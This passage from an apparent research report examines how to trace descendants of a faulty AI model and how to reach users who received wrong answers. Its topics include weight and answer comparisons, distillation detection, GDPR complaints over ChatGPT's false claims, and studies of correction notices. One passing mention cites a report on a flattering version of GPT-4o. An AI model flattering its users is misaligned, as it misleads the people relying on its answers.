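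A model's owners can also name the wrong parent model. In June 2024, a project called Llama3-V turned out to be largely a copy of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Anyone who relied on its stated origin would not have known that a correction to MiniCPM also applied to Llama3-V. Nobody has a good estimate of how often owners name the wrong parent.

### Inferring descent from weights

Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned version stays much closer to its base model than to an unrelated one. A tool called modelDNA (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) uses this to find a model's parent. It samples weights from the same positions in every model and compares them with those of 37 well-known base models. For a model with seven billion weights, it downloads 100–300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes and takes about two minutes.

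In a test on 13 models whose publishers had documented their origins, modelDNA identified the right parent every time. It raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models, although the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3%. But it missed SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers.

Someone who wants to hide a copy can reorder parts of its weights without changing its answers. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) describes a comparison that still works after this reordering. On small models with about 30 million weights, it perfectly separated descendants from independently trained and distilled models. *Independence Tests for Language Models*, by Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, takes a more formal approach. Under certain assumptions about structure and training, its tests give the exact probability that two independently trained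 models would be at least as similar as the pair being tested.

#### Which model came first?

A similarity score between two models is the same in both directions, so it can't show which one is the parent. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding a third model from the same family.

Suppose a base model's weights are at $(0,0)$ and two fine-tuned versions are at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. From the base model, the directions to the other two are at right angles, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0. From the version at $(1,0)$, the directions to the other two are $(-1,0)$ and $(-1,1)$, and the cosine is

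$$\frac{(-1)(-1)+0\cdot 1}{1\cdot\sqrt2}\approx 0.71.$$

The method takes the model with the lower cosine to be the parent. It can fail if fine-tuning moved both versions in similar directions, perhaps because they were trained on much the same data. If both moved equally far, the method works only when the cosine between their changes is below 0.5.

The method got 95.3% of parent-and-child decisions right across 176 models from 16 families. The researchers checked those decisions against what the models' owners had declared on Hugging Face, so some apparent mistakes could be errors in the owners' declarations.

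#### Taking a merge apart

A *merged model* combines the weights of several models, often by averaging them. If $x_i$ is the sample of weights from parent $i$ and $y$ the sample from the merged model, then approximately

$$y = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1,$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the share that parent $i$ contributed. For example, if one weight is 10.0 in the first parent, 10.2 in the second and 10.05 in the merged model, the second parent's share is 25%. Real merges are less tidy, so modelDNA finds the shares that best fit about 500,000 sampled weights.

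The tool recovered shares of 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1% for Monarch-7B, a merge whose maker had published shares of 36%, 34% and 30%. But it needs a list of possible parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir tested a model descended from Monarch-7B and left Monarch-7B off the list, the tool spread the shares over more distant ancestors and gave one of them 44%, although it did not classify the result as a merge.

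### Inferring descent from answers

Many models are available only through an API, which doesn't reveal their weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, therefore compare what models write. They give two models $T$ random prompts, chosen so that the next word isn't obvious, and calculate how often both continue with the same word or piece of a word:

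$$\mu = \frac{\text{number of matching continuations}}{T}.$$

Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the researchers make the same comparison with several unrelated models. They conclude that one model descends from another only if the two agree significantly more often than they would expect from either chance or these comparisons. In tests on over 600 models, 90–95% of the models they flagged were descendants, and they found 80–90% of all descendants.

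Li and colleagues got better results with the same method on their own set. Their percentages correspond to finding 146 of 160 descendants, with one false alarm in 2,400 comparisons. Hugging Face has about 2.9 million models. If 1,000 of them descended from a faulty base model, a search with these error rates would find about 910 and wrongly flag about 1,200 others. The 1,200 figure is very uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm.

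A search for models to correct could tolerate 1,200 false alarms, since the owners of the wrongly flagged models would only have to check whether their models give the wrong answer. A company has to be much surer before it accuses a rival of copying. Bin Adil and Aamir designed modelDNA with such disputes in mind, so it gives no verdict in doubtful cases. Someone searching for models to repair should follow up those cases too.

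### Finding distilled models

A distilled model may share no weights with its teacher, so modelDNA can't detect the connection. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, look for it in the probabilities that the student gives to different teachers' answers. Some answers are easy for any model to predict, so they compare the student with an earlier version of itself. The score for a possible teacher is

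$$\ell_\text{earlier}-\ell_\text{student},$$

where $\ell$ measures how badly each version predicts that teacher's answers. A high score means that training made the student better at predicting them. The method reports distillation only if one teacher leads the others by a large enough margin.

The method detected 13 of 19 students that the researchers had trained themselves, including all 12 students of two reasoning models but only one of seven students of Llama 3.3. The margin also has to be calibrated on known cases. Accuracy was 83% when those cases included other students of the same teacher and 61% when they didn't. In the harder setting, the method attributed five of the 19 students to the wrong teacher when the researchers removed the real one from the list.

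In a test on models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, hiding the teacher's reasoning and leaving only its final answers reduced the accuracy of identifying the teacher from 100% to zero. Many commercial models show users only the answer or a summary of the reasoning. Their developers can see the full reasoning, but student models trained on what users see never learned from it, so identification may fail even for the developers.

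*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) reports better detection, identifying 18 of 19 student models trained on maths and 15 of 19 trained on conversations. It made no false accusations when the real teacher was removed from the list of candidates. *Poster* (2026) describes a preliminary test that detected every distilled model with no false positives. But that test requires training a set of comparison models and knowing part of the suspected model's training data, which outsiders rarely know.

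Developers can make the search easier by adding a *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern, to the teacher's answers. They can later test other models for traces of it through those models' APIs. *Watermark Basins* (2026) finds that rewriting the answers before training, or fine-tuning the student afterwards, weakens the evidence.

### What software security does better

Programmers have a more reliable way to track what they use. They list each component and its version in a file, which a program called a package manager uses to install them. Other software can use this file to produce a *software bill of materials*, a list of everything in the finished program. Publicly known security flaws get a number in a shared catalogue called CVE. Tools such as GitHub's Dependabot compare a project's components with known flaws, alert the project's owner and propose the update.

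Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to record events, shows how much this can achieve. In December 2021 its maintainers released a fix for a flaw that let attackers take over a server by getting it to record a particular line of text. In Google's first count that month, over 80% of the affected Java packages used Log4j only indirectly, through other packages, so many of their owners may not have known they were using it.

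The security firm Veracode scanned applications that used Log4j between August and November 2023 and found that 38% had a vulnerable version. Most of those were very old releases with other flaws, and only 2.8% of the applications still had Log4Shell, the flaw that made the news. Sonatype, which runs the main repository of Java components, reported in 2024 that 13% of Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions. These figures aren't directly comparable because Veracode counted applications and Sonatype counted downloads. Veracode's customers are also probably more careful than average.

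Nearly all of the scanned applications were safe from the flaw two years later, a far better result than Avenell and colleagues got by emailing people who had written medical reviews. But the flaw was extremely well known, and installing the fix often only required changing a version number, whereas someone who fine-tuned a faulty model may have to repeat the training.

#### Component lists for AI

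An *AI bill of materials* adds models, training data and known limitations to the software list. Its intended readers include auditors, and firms that want to check a model before using it. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a free tool to generate such lists for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads.

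The average list scored 54 out of 100 for completeness. All of them identified the model and its version, but only 39% named any training data and 17% mentioned technical limitations. None gave the model's intended use, probably because some model cards omit it and the tool missed it in others. The bigger problem for corrections is that the fields that the study reports on don't include the model's parents, so even a list with a high score might not help anyone trace a faulty base model.

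The researchers generated these lists themselves, so the study doesn't show how many owners publish them or how many users read them. Medicine might be a good place to start, because US law has required makers of internet-connected medical devices since 2023 to give the regulator a list of each device's software components. The law doesn't mention model weights, however.

### Reporting one flaw to many providers

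Component lists help only after somebody has announced a flaw, and a person who finds a flaw in one chatbot may not know which others share it. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, legal protection for people who look for them in good faith, and a centre that would pass each report to every provider whose system might be affected. The centre would be useful even without lineage records, because unrelated models can share a flaw if they were trained on the same web pages.

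Parts of this already exist for security. In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software flaws since 1988, published a notice about two ways to get around safety training that worked on chatbots from several companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced that year that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. California and the EU require the largest developers to report certain serious incidents to public authorities, but not to other providers. None of these arrangements is designed for errors like a wrong drug dose, and small firms that fine-tune open-weight models are mostly outside them.

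### A hypothetical case

The hospital software firm in the earlier example fine-tuned an open-weight base model that gives the wrong dose for a drug. Suppose the firm names the base model in its record. A hobbyist merges the firm's version with another descendant of the same base model and names no parents. A start-up then trains a distilled model with a different structure on answers from the firm's version and keeps this secret. All three new models give the wrong dose.

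| Way of searching | Fine-tuned version | Merged model | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage record | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Hash of the base model | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Comparing weights | Very likely found | Probably found as a relative; its exact parents only if they are on the list | Missed |
| Comparing answers with the base model's | Probably found | Possibly found | Probably missed |
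| Distillation test | Not designed for this | Not designed for this | Sometimes found, if the firm's version is on the list of teachers |
| Asking about the dose | Found | Found | Found |

Asking each model about the dose is the only method that finds all three. It also avoids bothering owners whose fine-tuning happened to remove the error. But the tester needs access to each model and has to try several wordings of the question. Downloading and running 2.9 million models for each reported error would be far too expensive.

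It makes sense for the developer to combine the methods, using lineage records and weight comparisons to draw up a shortlist and then asking the models on it about the dose. This would probably find the fine-tuned and merged models, if their weights are public, but it would miss the start-up's model and any copy on a hospital's private server. To reach those, the developer has to publish the test questions along with the correction, so that owners can check their own models even if they don't know where the error came from.

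### What better records would cost

A public register of who uses which model would reveal firms' suppliers and customers and show attackers which hospitals run a model with a known weakness. Owners can instead keep private lists of their models and have software compare them with a public catalogue of flaws, as programmers already do. The disadvantage is that the developer never learns how many faulty copies are left.

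The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, most of which is due to apply from December 2027, takes this approach to ordinary software. Manufacturers will have to keep a component list but won't have to publish it, and the list needs to cover only direct components. A similar rule for AI would miss a faulty base model two steps back unless each supplier passed on its own list.

Trade secrecy is a harder problem, because a list of training data or teachers can reveal how a company made its model. Some owners also have legal reasons to hide a model's origins. Laufer and colleagues found that derived models often have looser licences than their parents, and that these sometimes appear to conflict with the parents' terms. As a compromise, companies could deposit the full record with an independent body that would disclose only whether one model depends on another. Companies would have to trust that body,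 and it couldn't detect a parent they had left out of the record.

Small developers have the least time for paperwork. A hobbyist who merges two models won't write a report on their training data, and if a rule required one, people would probably leave the forms blank or share fewer models. But recording a new model's parents should take almost no effort, because the software that fine-tunes or merges models already loads the parents' weights and could automatically write their hashes into the new model's files. It would be reasonable to expect everyone to record parents, and to require full records only from firms that sell models for purposes such as prescribing drugs.

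## Do correction notices reach and persuade the people who were misinformed?

Repairing a faulty model does not help people who have already received its wrong answers. If a chatbot told someone the wrong dose of a drug last month, that person may still be taking it. A correction helps them only if it reaches them and persuades them to stop relying on the old answer.

### What AI providers publish

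AI providers publish release notes, model cards and retirement notices. Any of these could contain a correction, but none is meant for someone who received a particular wrong answer.

Incident reports come closer to correction notices. In September 2025, Anthropic published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, about faults that had made Claude's answers worse for several weeks. One fault sent some questions to the wrong type of server. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misdirected. Anthropic could therefore estimate how many users were affected, but its report doesn't mention notifying them, and neither does OpenAI's report on the flattering version of GPT-4o. Users who read Anthropic's report couldn't tell which of their answers were bad. Providers may have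 warned some customers privately, especially businesses.

AI companies do write to individual users about other problems. In November 2025, after an attacker broke into the analytics company Mixpanel, OpenAI directly notified customers whose names and email addresses might have been exposed. Data protection laws often require such messages. But it's much harder to work out who received a wrong answer than whose details were in a stolen file.

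### What it would take to contact users

To tell people about a wrong drug dose, a provider would need to do three things.

1. **Keep the conversations.** Each answer has to be linked to an account.
2. **Find the answers with the error.** Users word their questions differently, so searching for one sentence won't find them all.
3. **Send the correction.** It should identify the conversation, so that the user can see what was wrong.

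Some records of chats exist. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI pays contractors to read real chats. But users can delete their chats, and some business customers have agreements under which the provider keeps nothing. If a hospital's app sends questions through an API, the provider can identify the hospital but probably not the patient.

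The search also has to be very accurate, because nearly all conversations are about something else. Suppose that 1,000 of 100 million conversations contain the wrong dose. Software finds 95% of these and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the rest. The share of flagged conversations that really contain the error is

$$\frac{950}{950+10{,}000}\approx 9\%.$$

Searching first for the drug's name would help. If that leaves 20,000 conversations, including all 1,000 with the error, the software could wrongly flag one in 100 of the others and 83% of its flags would still be correct. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that notices are feasible for errors about something with a distinctive name. An error of reasoning that turns up in conversations about many subjects would be much harder to trace.

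Privacy is another obstacle. According to Anthropic's postmortem, the company's privacy controls limit when engineers can look at conversations, which made the faults harder to diagnose. Software can search the chats without anyone reading them, but a correction email that names a drug could still reveal the user's illness to someone who shares their computer. It seems safer to send a general message and show the details only after the user logs in. The provider could also attach the correction to the old conversation, though this would reach only people who return to it.

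### False statements about people

Under Article 16 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can require an organisation to correct inaccurate personal data about them without undue delay. Article 17 gives them a right to have data deleted in certain cases, such as when the organisation had no lawful reason to use it. Article 19 requires the organisation to tell each recipient of the data about the correction or deletion, "unless this proves impossible or involves disproportionate effort". The person can also ask who the recipients were.

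If ChatGPT falsely tells 50 users that somebody is a murderer, those users are arguably recipients, and Article 19 of the GDPR would require OpenAI to inform them. OpenAI could reply that finding them would take disproportionate effort. That reply would be weaker if OpenAI kept better records, but the GDPR also bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it. Article 19 doesn't cover a wrong drug dose, because that isn't information about a person.

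#### How the complaints have gone

The best-known European complaints about false statements by ChatGPT have produced no ruling on whether OpenAI must correct them. The Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems filed one in April 2024 through his organisation, noyb, because ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for him. According to Fortune (2024), the complaint says OpenAI claimed it could not correct the error. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that OpenAI offered instead to block the information in answers to certain prompts, such as his name. The case reached a complaints unit of the Irish data protection authority in January 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* page still listed it as pending two years and five months after it was filed.

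In Poland, the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained that ChatGPT had invented details of his life. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI first blocked prompts that mentioned him, which he hadn't requested, and then told him that it couldn't correct the errors. His complaint proposes a filter that checks ChatGPT's answers against a database of corrections, much like the separate memory in the SERAC editing method. *OpenAI's ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks* (Newman, 2025) reported in May 2025 that a decision was weeks away. But *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026) found in March 2026 that Italy was the only European country whose authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period.

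The Italian authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 and ordered it to run a six-month public awareness campaign on radio and television, in print and online. The campaign would have reached far more people than a release note, but it was about the use of personal data in general, not particular false answers. The Court of Rome (2026) heard OpenAI's challenge on 18 March and annulled the decision. *Establish, Then Escape?* explains that the court ruled only on jurisdiction, not on whether OpenAI had broken the law. The court held that the case belonged to the Irish authority because OpenAI had set up an Irish office by the time of the fine.

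The most serious of the complaints is from Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence, Fortune (2025) reports. The Irish authority has led the case since June 2025, and noyb listed it as pending 20 months after filing it. ChatGPT has stopped calling him a murderer because it now searches the web, but noyb maintains that the falsehood remains in the system, according to Dawn (2025). In its summary of the complaint, noyb asks for an order to delete the false output and fine-tune the model, but doesn't mention telling anyone else who may have seen the accusation.

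In the United States, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters had embezzled money. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT warns users about mistakes and the journalist hadn't believed the claim. A Munich court ruled against Google, whose AI summaries of search results had falsely linked two publishers to scams (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (Techdirt, 2026) reports that the court held Google liable because it considered the summaries Google's own words. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent false statements, but it doesn't by itself get a correction to the people who read them.

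#### Do weights contain personal data?

How much OpenAI would have to correct depends partly on whether a model's weights contain personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model's weights don't, because they hold statistical relationships between fragments of words and no information about an identifiable person. On this view, which LexBlog calls the "Hamburg thesis", the rights to correction and deletion would apply to the model's answers but not to the model itself.

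The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a different view in December 2024. According to the privacy association IAPP, the board doesn't accept that models trained on personal data are always anonymous and wants authorities to examine each case. A model counts as anonymous if there is only an insignificant chance of someone extracting personal data from its weights or getting it by asking the model questions.

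The dispute is harder to settle when the statement is false. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, notes that such a statement is often new rather than copied from something false in the training data, and asks whether it is personal data. The answer depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. ChatGPT's claim about Holmen used his full name and resembled parts of his real life, so there is a strong case that it is personal data. Still, OpenAI may never have had a stored sentence about a murder to delete.

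Whether the model will repeat the claim matters more to the person concerned. A tester could switch off web search and ask about Holmen in many different ways. If the model repeated the accusation, web search would only have hidden the problem. The legal question of whether weights contain personal data matters most for open-weight models. If they do, everyone who downloaded the weights is arguably a recipient under Article 19, and the developer may not know who those people are.

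### A direct letter

Direct notice can work well when the people affected are easy to identify, as they were for *Disability Studies Quarterly*. Two weeks after publishing an issue in 2026, the journal heard from a reader whom one paper had cited for an article they never wrote. Brune, Grushkin and Nebraska Lynch report in their *Editors' Introduction* (2026) that they then checked all 117 footnotes in the paper and found five more citations that appeared to be AI inventions. The author confirmed having used AI to generate references. The journal retracted the paper and wrote to the scholars falsely cited in it.

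One of the six was Sarah Richardson, a historian of science at Harvard. According to Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026), the editor's email of 31 March apologised for the error and told her about the retraction. Richardson called the message "exceptionally thoughtful and caring", and suspected that most invented citations are never discovered.

This took effort, but the editors only had to contact a short list of people with public email addresses. They wrote to the scholars whose names the paper had misused, not to its readers, whom they probably couldn't identify. The equivalent for a chatbot would be a letter to Holmen, which would not correct a neighbour who had read the chatbot's false claim that he was a murderer.

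Other journals do less. *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) describes a November 2025 paper that cites a nonexistent *Nature* article under the name of a founder of Retraction Watch, a publication about correcting papers. The journal still hadn't updated the paper a year later.

### Do people stop using information after a correction?

Even people who read and remember a correction may still rely on the error. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*. *Interventions to Limit the Continued Influence Effect Across Contexts* (Branco, 2025) defines it as relying on information even after it has been established as false.

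In a classic 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. One message said that cans of oil paint and gas cylinders had been stored in a closet. A later correction said the closet had been empty. When the researchers asked questions such as what might have caused the explosions, many people still mentioned the paint and gas, including some who could recall the correction.

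The correction ruled out paint and gas as the cause of the fire without giving another explanation. When Johnson and Seifert told people that the cause was arson instead, those people mentioned the paint and gas much less often. This is a problem for retraction notices, because they rarely offer a replacement for the finding they withdraw.

In 2014, Tobias Greitemeyer tested how a real retraction affected readers' beliefs. People read about a study linking height above the ground, such as being at the top of an escalator, to helpful behaviour. Some then learned that the journal had retracted the study because the data were fabricated. They believed the finding less than readers who weren't told, but more than people who had never read about it. Those who had thought of reasons why the finding might be true tended to keep believing it.

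#### How large is the effect?

Meta-analyses differ on how well corrections work, partly because they make different comparisons. A 2018 analysis of 65 studies with 23,604 participants, summarised by PsyPost (2018), found that corrections had a moderate effect on belief in misinformation. The average correlation was 0.35, where 0 means no effect. It was 0.48 for claims researchers had invented for an experiment but only 0.14 for real-world misinformation.

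In a 2020 analysis, Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky found that, across 32 studies, people who had seen both a false claim and its correction still differed slightly, on average, from people who had seen neither (a correlation of –0.05). So in these experiments, a correction usually removed most of the false claim's effect.

The most pessimistic result comes from a 2023 analysis of science misinformation by Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracin, with 205 results from 60,861 participants. The average correction moved beliefs by 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from –0.06 to 0.43. Because that interval includes both no effect and a useful one, the analysis seems to leave open whether corrections help on average. Chan and Albarracin (2025) defend their stronger conclusion, that attempts to debunk science misinformation are on average unsuccessful, in a reply to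 critics who argue that corrections do work.

The average may not mean much anyway. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, objects to such averages because meta-analyses almost always include badly designed studies. An average over corrections about vaccines, politics and fictional fires also poorly predicts how someone will respond to a message about a drug dose. Most people have no stake in the old dose, so they will probably accept a new one more readily than a correction to a political belief.

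#### Writing a better notice

Comparisons between kinds of correction are more useful for deciding what to send. Chan and Albarracin found that detailed corrections worked better. In Walter and Tukachinsky's analysis, corrections worked better when they came from the source of the misinformation, and worse after a delay or when people had seen the false claim several times. These comparisons are mostly between different studies, so other differences between the studies could explain some of the results, but following the advice takes little effort.

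A notice correcting a chatbot's answer about a medicine should therefore say, for example, that the chatbot gave the daily maximum as eight tablets, that the correct maximum is four, and that the chatbot had confused two strengths of the tablet. It should also tell anyone who has taken more than four in a day what to do. A message that "an earlier answer about your medicine may have been inaccurate" would be a poor notice because it omits these details. Repeating the wrong number is unlikely to strengthen people's belief in it. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that strengthened the false belief.

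### When the correction comes from a chatbot

A chatbot could deliver a correction and answer the user's questions about it, and experiments suggest that this can be persuasive. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to each person's own reasons for believing it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

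In another 2024 experiment, by Matthew DeVerna and colleagues, ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of false news headlines, but showing people its verdicts didn't significantly improve their ability to tell true headlines from false ones. The verdicts could also mislead them. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly labelled them false, and believed false headlines more when it was unsure about them.

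In both studies, the chatbot corrected claims from elsewhere, not its own earlier answers. Corrections to its own answers might work better, since they would come from the original source, or worse, if users lost confidence in everything it told them. Researchers could test this by giving people a wrong answer from a chatbot and correcting it a week later through the same chatbot, by email or not at all. As in the warehouse experiment, they should then ask questions that depend on the fact, not just whether people remember the correction.

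### Would people ignore frequent notices?

A common objection to correction notices is that users would soon learn to ignore them. There is good evidence for this in medicine, where prescribing software warns doctors about possible drug problems. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings. A 2017 study of 112 clinicians by Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that each extra reminder during a patient's visit made the clinician 30% less likely to accept one. If that rate held, a clinician who got five reminders would be about a quarter as likely to accept each as one who got a single reminder.

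But people heed some frequent warnings more than others. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt examined more than 25 million browser warnings in 2013. Firefox users clicked past only 7% of warnings about malicious software, while Chrome users clicked past 70% of warnings about a website's security certificate. The designs differed, but much of the gap is probably because certificate warnings were often false alarms. Ancker and colleagues also found that clinicians accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats. Both results suggest that notices lose their effect mainly when they are irrelevant or repetitive.

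The objection is therefore strongest against sending every correction to everyone. Suppose a provider corrects 1,000 errors a year, each of which affected one user in 10,000. Sending every notice to everyone would give each user 1,000 a year, nearly three a day. If only the affected users were notified, each user would receive an average of one notice every ten years. With the poor matching in the first illustration, where only 9% of flagged conversations contained the error, the average would rise to about one a year, and most notices would be about errors that weren't in the user's conversation.

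Heavy users would get more notices than average, and some errors are too trivial for a message. A provider could reserve direct notices for answers that might affect someone's health, money, legal position or reputation, and put the rest in a searchable public list. The permanent reminder that a chatbot can make mistakes can't replace these notices, because it appears next to right and wrong answers alike. A patient who was given a wrong dose wouldn't learn from it that the dose was wrong.
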